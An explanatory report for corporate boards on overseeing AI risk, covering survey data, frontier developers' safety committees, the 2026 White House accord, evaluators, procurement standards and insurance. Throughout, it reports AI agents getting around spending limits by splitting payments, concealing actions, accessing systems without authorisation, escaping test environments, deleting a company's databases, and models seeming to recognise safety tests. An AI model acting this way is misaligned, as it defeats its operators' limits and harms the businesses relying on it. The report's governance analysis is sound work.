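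In the same survey, 26% of respondents said their board discussed AI at every meeting, and 32% said it came up mainly when the board set strategy. Another 19% said their board discussed it only if management raised it, 13% said rarely, and 9% said twice a year. Protiviti says that in more than 40% of organisations AI is an ad hoc topic, raised "rarely or only when management brings it up". The figure exceeds 40% only if it includes the boards that discuss AI twice a year, which seems scheduled rather than ad hoc.

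NACD's finding that 62% of boards had set aside time for AI is consistent with Protiviti's, because a board that holds one long discussion a year has set aside time but doesn't discuss AI at every meeting. Protiviti also surveyed organisations worldwide, more than a quarter of them with revenue below $100 million, and its respondents may not have counted committee meetings.

Discussing AI at every meeting keeps directors up to date, but it can become a routine in which management shows the same slide each quarter. A better schedule might depend on what the company's AI is allowed to do. The board of a hotel group that uses AI to draft emails may need only one report a year. The board of a manufacturer whose AI agent makes payments should probably get a report every quarter, and also before anyone raises the agent's payment limit.

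### What to measure and when to tell the board

Protiviti suggests that boards track more than a dozen measures, including the share of AI uses running at scale, returns against the business case, and the trend in management's confidence. A few deal with risk, such as the share of major AI projects that have had a formal review and how often serious AI problems reach the board. The list includes projects delayed by missing skills or old infrastructure, but not projects that management stopped or restricted because they were unsafe. The number of projects stopped or restricted is the most important one for a board that wants to know whether reviews matter. If reviewers changed none of 60 projects, the review was a formality unless the projects were unusually good.

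Management also has to know which incidents it must report to the board before the next regular report. Yim and colleagues advise executives to tell the board about warnings on key risks, including less serious ones, and not to play them down. They suggest that boards consider the source of a warning, the size of the possible harm, whether there have been similar signals, and what management is already doing.

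A reporting threshold based on an agent's behaviour would have brought the manufacturer's €46,000 invoice to the board. Many companies would set the threshold by financial loss because that is easy to apply, but even a €1 threshold would have missed the invoice, since the company lost nothing. A behavioural rule could cover any case in which an agent got around a limit, concealed what it had done, or used access that nobody had given it. This would include some trivial incidents, so the committee chair could receive a short note on each one and decide which deserve a meeting.

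### When to pay for outside advice

An outside expert can tell directors things that management doesn't know or would rather not mention, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on that advice in good faith. In Protiviti's survey, 34% of board members said their board used guest speakers and outside advisers to learn about AI. Saviano (2024), in *Politicians and nonprofits will struggle to keep AI in check*, proposes a council of specialists in ethics, law, technology and human rights to assess a company's AI. Saviano, who leads EY's work on AI for boards, regards the *Caremark* standard as a bare minimum and argues that directors also have a responsibility to society. He is one of the few advisers to mention threats to humanity when writing about boards, though none of his recommendations specifically address them.

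Boards will get more from an adviser if they choose the adviser themselves and ask a narrow question, such as "Can this agent move money without approval, and has it tried?" That question has an answer, though the adviser would need to read the agent's log to find it. If the board asks "Is our AI governance good?", the adviser is likely to write a long report and propose more work.

### Does 8% or 54% of companies oversee AI?

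Published figures on board oversight of AI vary so widely that they could support the claim that almost no companies have it or that most do.

| Source | Companies | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | Disclosed board-level oversight of AI | 8% |
| Wenger (Glass Lewis) | S&P 100, 2025 proxy statements | Disclosed oversight by the board or a committee | 54% |
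| Niemann (EY) | Fortune 100, 2025 filings | Named AI risk as part of the board's oversight of risk | 48% |

Company size explains most of the gap between the ISS and Glass Lewis figures, so both can be right. The S&P 100 consists of some of the most valuable listed companies in the US, which have big legal departments and attentive investors, while most of the companies ISS covered are far smaller. ISS found 245 companies with disclosed oversight. If these include all 54 that Glass Lewis found in the S&P 100, only 191 remain among the other 2,948 companies, or about 6%.

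The choice of documents also affects the figures. Glass Lewis read proxy statements, while EY appears to have used annual reports as well, and for fewer than 100 companies. NACD's *Cybersecurity Oversight Disclosures* says EY's parallel cybersecurity figures cover the 80 Fortune 100 companies that filed both documents, since some large companies have no listed shares. If the AI figures use the same group, 48% represents about 38 companies. EY's data also stops at the end of July 2025, while Glass Lewis covered the whole year, and these disclosures are spreading fast enough that the extra five months could make a difference.

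Niemann's 48% also reflects a broad definition of oversight. It includes companies that merely list AI among many risks the board oversees, as well as a few that devote a section of the proxy statement to it. The figures for committee oversight are similar. Glass Lewis found that 63% of the companies with disclosed oversight gave it to a committee, which is 34% of the S&P 100. EY's figure is about 40%.

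All three count what companies wrote, which isn't the same as what their boards do. ISS found that 9% of companies disclosed an AI policy and concluded that most were adopting AI in a "policy vacuum", but a company can have a policy without publishing it. Surveys can err in the other direction, because respondents can overstate what their boards do. IBM's finding that 98% of firms assign AI risk at board level is hard to reconcile with any of these filings. The true share of boards that oversee AI in some form is probably well above 8%. None of these counts measures how many boards would hear about an AI agent that ignored its instructions.

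### Directors with AI expertise

Figures on boards' AI expertise depend heavily on whether one counts companies or directors. According to EY figures reported by Henderson and Smith, 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11% in 2022, but only 5% of directors had such experience, up from 1%. An S&P 500 board has about 11 members, so 5% of directors is roughly 275 people, spread over 185 companies. The typical company with any AI experience on its board has one or two such directors and nine or ten others. The Conference Board puts the share of directors with AI expertise at 2.7%. A stricter definition would explain why this is lower than EY's figure, as would data from an earlier year, since EY's figure has risen quickly.

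In ISS's larger group, 16% of companies disclosed a director with AI skills, and only 4% had two or more. ISS warns that relying on a single expert is risky because the other directors may defer to her, and she may leave.

Niemann reports that 44% of the Fortune 100 companies mentioned AI in their directors' qualifications in 2025, up from 26% a year earlier. Some of the increase comes from rewritten biographies, since most of the companies that added AI experience did so for people who were already on the board. The experience ranged from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics. Both may be useful, but the certificate probably won't help a director judge whether a new rule has stopped an AI agent from working around its limits.

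Boards don't seem to prioritise recruiting specialists. In a PwC survey, 81% of directors rated cultural fit very important in a new colleague, while 27% said the same of specialised expertise. This is partly sensible, because directors vote on everything from pay to acquisitions, and a board of specialists who can't work together would do all of it worse. But choosing for fit can also favour people who don't ask uncomfortable questions, and asking them would be most of an AI expert's job. A board that doesn't want to give up a seat could instead have an independent adviser attend the relevant committee.

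### Does stronger oversight bring better results?

Two consulting firms say that organisations whose boards pay more attention to AI get better results from it. In Protiviti's survey, 63% of organisations reporting high returns from AI discussed it at every board meeting, compared with 13% of those reporting low returns. Grant Thornton's *Make your board a springboard for AI benefits* (2026) surveyed 950 business leaders and classed 11% of their organisations as having strong board oversight. Of these, 28% had fully integrated AI into their operations, compared with 14% of the whole sample.

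The causation could easily run the other way. A board naturally spends more time on AI when AI earns money or runs a large part of the business. Protiviti's low-return group includes organisations that had barely started and so had little to discuss. The type of company could also explain both results, since 55% of boards in technology, media and telecommunications discussed AI at every meeting, and these companies have obvious uses for it. Neither firm followed companies over time to see whether returns improved after the board changed its habits.

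Both surveys also rely on respondents' views of their own organisations. Someone enthusiastic about AI may rate the returns, the board and the company's controls all highly. Protiviti's survey found that 95% of organisations with high returns were confident of integrating AI effectively, but its summary makes the link look stronger by saying that 95% of confident organisations are seeing significant returns. Only 18% of the sample reported high returns, while 58% were confident, so about three in ten confident organisations had high returns.

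For a reader interested in safety, the main limitation is that neither firm measured it directly. Protiviti measured perceived returns. Grant Thornton measured integration, innovation, quality and whether AI was underperforming. Its closest question to safety was whether leaders were confident of passing an independent audit of their AI controls. Of the organisations with strong oversight, 37% were very confident, compared with 22% overall. A board could meet Grant Thornton's definition of strong oversight without ever refusing a project, because the definition requires only that the board has had briefings on AI, set expectations about policy, and included AI in its regular oversight.

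Neither firm reported how many incidents the companies had, how serious they were, or whether a board had stopped one. Grant Thornton reports that organisations with strong oversight were almost three times as likely to have fully integrated AI agents, and presents this as a benefit. It may well be one, but those organisations also have more agents that could go wrong. A company that had given its agents too much freedom, but had not yet had a serious incident, would also score well on this measure.

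## Boards of the companies that build frontier AI

The board of the company that trained the underlying model can withhold it from every customer or require more testing before release, while the manufacturer's board can restrict only the manufacturer's own agents. Directors of a frontier developer also have less excuse for treating misalignment and catastrophic risk as someone else's problem, since many of the warnings come from their own researchers.

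Some rules now make AI risk part of directors' work. SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. They must also let employees who work on such risks report dangers anonymously, and share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or a similar independent body. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this request, and Meta declined to sign.

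### The 2023 crisis at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a business, and its directors' duty was to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, as Microsoft had offered them jobs, and within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

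One of them, Helen Toner, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported a specific case in a 2025 book about Altman. In the winter of 2022, when the directors were discussing three contentious additions to GPT-4, Altman told them that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved all three. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one.

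The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board. In its March 2024 summary of the findings, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two explanations overlap, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust management's description of a safety review.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to replace the chief executive, Sam Altman, but did not explain their reasons well enough to keep the support of staff or investors. The company later enlarged the board, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

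### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, at first with Altman as a member. That September it made the committee independent of management and appointed Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind Altman's dismissal still on the board; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI said management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases and report on how models behaved afterwards. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

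Management still makes the first decision. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a group of staff reviews the tests and makes a recommendation to Altman or someone he designates, who then decides. The committee can examine that decision and ask for more information, and the board can reverse the decision. Like the directors in 2023, the committee's members mostly see what management sends them, though one of them is a machine learning professor, who has a better chance of noticing what is missing.

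In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this on conditions that strengthened the committee:

- The committee belongs to the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors.
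- It can require safety measures up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and see the safety information its directors get.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

These are probably the strongest formal powers any frontier developer has given a board committee, but it is unclear whether the committee has used them. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed one, because its proceedings are confidential.

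### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and select their own successors. When Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, the trust could elect one of five directors and was due to gain the right to elect a majority in stages. Its choices have included Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the data company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

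The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. Under Anthropic's safety policy as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided on releases and told the board and the trust afterwards. A trustee who disagreed would have had to persuade the directors or replace them. Replacing directors takes much longer than launching a model, so the trust is better suited to stopping a gradual drift from the company's mission than a single bad release.

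The 2023 terms also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as protection in case an untested structure went wrong, but it makes the trust's independence depend partly on who holds the votes.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. In the prospectus, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report cited in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). It also set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Lawyers had the usual reasons to include such a warning, but the wording is far more specific than the general language about flawed algorithms in Microsoft's 2018 filing. The warning would make it difficult for Anthropic's directors to claim later that nobody had raised the possibility.

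The listing also made it much easier for shareholders to sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. Delaware law lets shareholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation bring such a claim only if they hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed one, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At a valuation of $2 trillion, a 2% stake would cost $40 billion, so a pension fund or a wealthy campaigner can now bring a claim that only a few giant investors could have brought before. Winning would still be difficult, because the law protects directors whose decision was informed, free of personal interest and not plainly unreasonable.

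As a listed company, Anthropic must also publish financial results every quarter, which gives investors more chances to complain if a delayed model reduces its revenue. But its proxy statements will have to describe the board's committees and how the board oversees risk.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The other large developers also have written procedures for dangerous models, but these give most of the work to executives and staff.

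| Company | Safety document | Who reviews or decides | Related board committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Internal councils, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | Alphabet's audit and compliance committee; Alphabet agreed in 2025 to create a separate one for risk and compliance |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | A leadership team, which can approve a model or demand more tests or safeguards | Privacy and product compliance |
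| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Executive officers or their delegates | Environmental, social and public policy |
| SpaceX (xAI) | xAI's Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Staff designated as "risk owners" | None named in the framework |

Alphabet agreed to create its new committee to settle a shareholder suit about antitrust, not AI safety. Microsoft's committee advises on responsible AI and several other subjects. Any of these boards could order the chief executive to hold back a model, but only if someone gave the directors a reason in time.

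xAI's framework does contain something rare, a numerical limit on a form of misalignment. It says xAI will deploy a model only if the model is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Directors could check that limit without any technical training, and might well ask why it is so loose.

Directors at three of these companies could also lose their seats for opposing the founders. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, Musk has long held a majority at SpaceX, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority at Alphabet. A director who blocked a release that Zuckerberg wanted would depend on his votes for re-election.

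### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

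1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls again from outside.
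4. **An independent committee of the board** oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

This closely resembles the Three Lines Model that internal auditors recommend to any company, with an outside auditor added. Directors would benefit mainly from hearing about safety from people other than the executives who want to launch the model. In Mascellino's description, the committee must get problems fixed but has no explicit power to stop a release, so it is weaker on that point than OpenAI's existing committee.

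The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that the idea came from Zuckerberg, one of the chief executives the new committees are meant to oversee. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, adds that Zuckerberg circulated the draft before the lunch where the executives agreed to it, and that the text set no penalties or timeline. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

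The six companies agreed on deadlines with a White House task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a committee could hold its first meeting without an audit report.

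OpenAI's committee predates the accord by more than two years, and Meta and Alphabet have committees that could take on the work. The December dates do not require any company to name its committee's members or publish the committee's conclusions, so the companies could meet all five commitments without outsiders learning whether the committees had found anything wrong. The accord has still given other boards a model to copy, and EY's Smith and colleagues have already written about it for directors.

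### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, the non-profit AI evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

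These evaluators could tell directors things that a consultant usually can't, because they can see how a company tests its models as well as the results it chooses to present. If directors are told that a new model passed its safety tests, an evaluator working inside the company could find out whether the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, how many versions failed first, and whether the engineers who ran the tests believe the result. METR had already done a smaller review of this kind in 2025, when it examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument, and a director would most need to hear about those parts.

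The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI announced cover access and publication but don't include a right to address the board. Directors can read a published report, but they may need a private meeting to learn about redacted passages or information requests that the company refused. The accord could provide that meeting if a company chose its embedded evaluator as its external auditor, since the auditor's reports are supposed to go to the board committee.

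The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR can only publish its findings and hope that management or the directors act on them.

### Has a board ever delayed a release?

In the clearest recent delay, OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News also reported the decision in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

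OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Both decisions are strong evidence that concern about misalignment can change what a frontier developer does, because OpenAI named the behaviour that worried it and gave up something valuable. Announcing the delay the day before the White House meeting also helped OpenAI's reputation, but a company that wanted only good publicity could have made a smaller sacrifice than withholding a new model.

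They are much weaker evidence about the board. Beaumont credits the researchers' concerns for the delay and doesn't mention the directors. Two earlier cases also provide no evidence that directors overruled management. In July 2025, Altman postponed the release of a downloadable model, saying OpenAI needed to run more safety tests. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws.

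There seems to be no public case of one of these boards stopping a release that management wanted. The boards may simply accept what management proposes. Or executives may hold back a doubtful model because they expect the committee to object, in which case the committee is effective even though it never votes against anything. Minutes showing what the directors received and asked would help distinguish these explanations, but the companies keep them confidential.

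One report suggests that warnings can still reach executives and go no further. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from people inside the company, months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. The Safety and Security Committee could have demanded changes if it had heard those warnings, but without them its power to halt a release would have been of little use.

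### Independence and commercial pressure

Critics doubt that a few part-time directors can restrain companies with so much money at stake. In October 2025, everyone on the OpenAI foundation's board except Kolter was also a director of the company it controls. The attorneys general gave the foundation a year to have at least one more director who isn't on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards have to judge whether decisions they helped make for the company serve the foundation's mission.

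The accord has met similar criticism. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who is sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the danger. The article also notes that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to.

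The companies answer that the accord is a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it wasn't meant to be all the industry would ever do, and Amodei, who has called for slower development, said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the same university as Jia, sees merit in the approach because it leaves companies room to innovate, including in safety.

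Altman has responded to the charge of commercial pressure by saying that OpenAI already accepts delays. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," he told CNBC. According to Basu, he also said that OpenAI would put off its own stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private would spare OpenAI's directors the quarterly scrutiny that Anthropic's directors now face, though OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

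Independent directors can't remove the pressure from rivals. If OpenAI's committee holds back a model for three months, OpenAI loses sales, and customers who want a more persistent agent can buy one from a competitor whose board scrutinized its model less. The committee may still be right to delay, because releasing the model would add to the danger. But a board's decision binds only its own company, and the accord doesn't commit the other signatories to wait.

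## Buying AI: what customers ask of vendors

A company can refuse to buy an AI system, or buy it only on certain terms. Several people inside the company can stop a purchase. Each looks for particular problems, but rarely for misalignment.

### From business case to renewal

Suppose the manufacturer is buying its payment agent for the first time, at €60,000 a year. The purchase would typically go through six steps, though the details vary by company.

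| Step | What people decide | Who can block it | What the board is likely to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business case | Whether the agent would save more than it costs | Whoever controls the budget, here the head of finance | Nothing, unless the cost needs board approval |
| Shortlist | Which vendors to consider | Procurement, chief information officer | Nothing |
| Security and legal review | How the vendor protects data and which laws apply | Chief information security officer, general counsel, privacy team | At most a line in a later report |
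| Trial | Whether the agent works on the company's own invoices | The staff who would use it, chief information officer | Good results, if the sponsor wants a bigger budget |
| Contract | Price, liability, audits and exit | General counsel, procurement | Only very large contracts |
| Renewal | Whether to keep paying | Head of finance, chief information officer | Nothing, unless something has gone wrong |

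Cost tends to determine which purchases need board approval, so a €60,000 payment agent would not reach the directors of a €2 billion company, even though it could pay out millions in a year. *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a memo for directors by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, recommends basing approval thresholds on how the company will use a system and how sensitive the data is, and reporting regularly on high-risk vendors. If the threshold covered any system that can move money, the payment agent would go to the board whatever its price.

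The memo also warns that vendors may add AI to software a company already uses without triggering a new review. Because the company isn't making a purchase, the people listed in the table have no purchase to block.

Safety research is unlikely to influence which vendors buyers shortlist. In a survey of business AI buyers reported by CFOtech, 57% used industry analysts to find and shortlist vendors. Futurum's *What's Driving IT Buying Decisions in 2026* puts the combined influence of vendors' own information on business purchases at 47.3%. A buyer would therefore hear about an evaluator's findings at this stage only if an analyst or a vendor mentioned them.

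A legal review can end a purchase. Simpplr, which sells company intranet software, interviewed executives who were choosing AI products. One, a data and platform leader at a digital bank, stopped evaluating a much-praised search product after lawyers objected that the vendor would not guarantee to keep customer data out of its model training. The bank is anonymous and the story appears on a vendor's blog, but it describes a real decision and the reason for it. It also shows why privacy concerns affect purchases so often. The lawyers had a yes-or-no question, laws that made the answer matter, and the authority to say no, and few companies have any of these for misalignment.

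A trial is the best chance to see misaligned behaviour before signing. Buyers surveyed by Fortune (2026) wanted to see products work on their own messy data, and had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work or compliance. But a trial that only measures errors would probably miss the payment agent's problem, because the agent would match invoices correctly for weeks and split an invoice only when a large invoice, an absent manager and a deadline coincided. To see the problem, someone would have to set up that situation on purpose. Many of the surveyed buyers doubted they would renew even tools they used daily, so the company will probably get another chance to ask about the agent's behaviour within a year or so.

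### What buyers say they look for

Surveys mostly find that AI buyers choose vendors based on expertise, data protection, integration and price. In a survey of 876 decision-makers by the research firm Futurum, 52% chose expertise and experience with AI as a selection criterion, 51% chose data handling and privacy controls, and 45% chose price. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026) covered 306 senior executives in IT and AI roles across 38 countries. They prioritized security and integration, and preferred predictable pricing linked to value.

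Neither firm reports a result for a vendor's safety record or for alignment. The closest result comes from the survey covered by CFOtech, in which buyers said what makes them trust a supplier. Transparent explanations of how products work came first at 46%, followed by customer case studies at 41%, proof of large-scale use at 40%, performance benchmarks at 37% and independent third-party validation at 36%. Third-party validation would include an outside evaluation of misalignment, but most buyers probably had speed tests or security audits in mind.

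Some of Simpplr's interviewees sound more cautious. The chief information officer of a construction company said, "Governance of AI is more important than capability of AI." A chief digital officer at a financial company scored products on ten criteria and put security and permissions first, ahead of what the AI could do. Permissions matter for misalignment because an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. But Simpplr's examples are about who can see which data, and an agent with the right permissions can still use them to get around a rule.

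What these surveys ask depends partly on who reads them. Verdantix offers its data to technology providers for planning, and Futurum tells vendors why their marketing fails with buyers. A research firm has little reason to include "safety record" as an answer option until vendors compete on it. The surveys show that buyers care a lot about privacy and security, but they don't measure how many would care about misalignment if asked.

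### Questionnaires, purchasing rules and standards

Large buyers usually send vendors a standard questionnaire, copy model contract terms or ask for a certificate rather than write their own questions. HECVAT, for example, is a questionnaire that universities send to software vendors. Governments write purchasing rules for their own agencies, and auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance, wrote a newer standard, AIUC-1, specifically for AI agents.

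| Instrument | Parts that bear on misalignment | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| HECVAT 4 | Whether the product limits a language model's privileges, and whether its actions need human intervention | Data protection, security, accessibility |
| US federal purchasing memos, April and December 2025 | Notice of new AI features; model or system cards | Use of government data, dependence on one vendor, political neutrality |
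| EU model contract clauses for public buyers, 2025 | Human oversight, logs | Data quality, documentation, accuracy, security |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Processes for monitoring systems and reporting problems | Policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments |
| AIUC-1 | Limits on agents' actions, outside tests of those limits, logs, a store of model cards | Data, security, harmful or wrong outputs |

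The US government asked for these documents in its December memo because the White House wants language models to be truthful and politically neutral. A system card collected for that purpose may also describe how a model behaved when researchers gave it a reason to deceive them, but agency staff might read only the pages about bias.

AIUC-1 comes closest to addressing misalignment. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* sets out the January 2026 version, which has 49 controls. One requires safeguards that restrict an agent to actions consistent with its "operational context and declared objectives". Another requires safeguards on tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software, against unauthorised actions and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. Outside testers must check tool calls at least every three months, and the vendor must log the agent's actions.

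The other controls mostly deal with data, security, and harmful or false output. The two under "Society" cover people misusing AI for cyberattacks or weapons, not an AI system acting on its own. AIUC-1 also requires vendors to check the developer of the model they build on, but only for data handling, personal information, security and legal compliance. A vendor could pass without reading anything the developer had published about misalignment. The standard requires plans for three kinds of failure (breaches, harmful outputs and hallucinations), and the payment agent's five transfers don't fit any of them. No control requires a vendor to warn its customers that the agent has worked around a limit while working for another customer.

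AIUC-1's tests could have caught the payment agent, depending on what the tester tried. If the tester told the agent to pay €46,000 in one transfer, the transfer would fail and the tester might record a pass. The tester would also need to try a queue that the agent could clear only by breaking the rule. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, recommends monitoring "the sequence and consequences of actions" as well as final outputs. A payment system that did this would add up the five transfers.

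### How much a certificate is worth

Vendors already use these certificates to sell their products. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, found that the maker of the coding tool Cursor had added AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 to its security page by late August. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises an audit for vendors who want to show that their agents are safe enough for business use.

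In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser explains why buyers should not rely on the certification logo alone. The vendor decides which agent to certify, and which tools and data to include. It also picks the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. This is a fair point, but it applies only to losses that AIUC insures.

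AIUC's first accredited auditor was Schellman, the firm behind the survey on who approves AI purchases. Zeltser also contrasts AIUC, which accredits its own auditors, with SOC 2, a widely used audit of vendors' security governed by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the AICPA joined AIUC in October 2026 in offering a certification for AI systems and agents. This gives AIUC's work more standing with finance departments, but the vendor's choice of scope will still matter.

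ISO/IEC 42001 has independent accreditation, but it certifies how a company manages AI rather than how a particular agent behaves. Zeltser suggests looking for both certificates. He would also ask which model version the audit covered and what the latest quarterly test found. The manufacturer could ask both questions in one email, and would learn more from the test results than from the certificate.

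### Liability caps and indemnities

A vendor's contract usually caps what the vendor will pay if something goes wrong, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. The contract may also include an indemnity, a promise to pay if someone else sues the customer, typically for copyright infringement. Cleary Gottlieb says that AI vendors often limit these indemnities or exclude AI-generated output from them.

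Neither would help much if a misaligned agent harmed the customer itself. If the manufacturer resold the purchasing agent's unwanted €40 million steel order at a 10% loss, it would lose €4 million. If the agent cost €60,000 a year and the vendor's liability was capped at one year's fees, the manufacturer could recover at most 1.5% of that loss. The indemnity wouldn't apply, because nobody had sued.

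Cleary Gottlieb advises companies to negotiate ownership of outputs, audit rights, indemnities for copyright and privacy claims, and limits on how vendors use company data. It also recommends controls to stop AI agents from getting around the company's security. But its list of contract terms doesn't include a right to suspend payment if an agent works around a limit, or a right to be notified if the same model has done so elsewhere.

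### What insurers exclude

Companies would normally turn to insurance for losses that the vendor won't cover, but some types of policy are starting to exclude AI while others explicitly cover it. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes the confusion from a security leader's point of view. In January 2026, the US body that drafts standard insurance wording released its first generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to others. Large insurers have asked regulators to approve exclusions in directors' and officers' and professional liability policies, some of which would bar any claim arising from the use of AI. Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, have added wording that explicitly covers AI.

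Even the cyber policies may not cover damage caused by a misaligned agent. Salangsang gives the example of PocketOS. In April 2026, its coding agent used an access token with too many permissions and deleted the company's live databases and backups in nine seconds. Cyber policies usually assume an intruder, but nobody had broken into PocketOS. A policy with a stated limit of $5 million may also pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

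Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes insurers reviewing their policy wording after agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and attacked companies. The insurers are mostly clarifying existing cover rather than adding exclusions. QBE treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk" and pays if an AI event leads to an ordinary cyber incident. The steel order would not qualify. According to the article, some insurers may consider a costly decision by an agent working as designed to be outside cyber insurance altogether.

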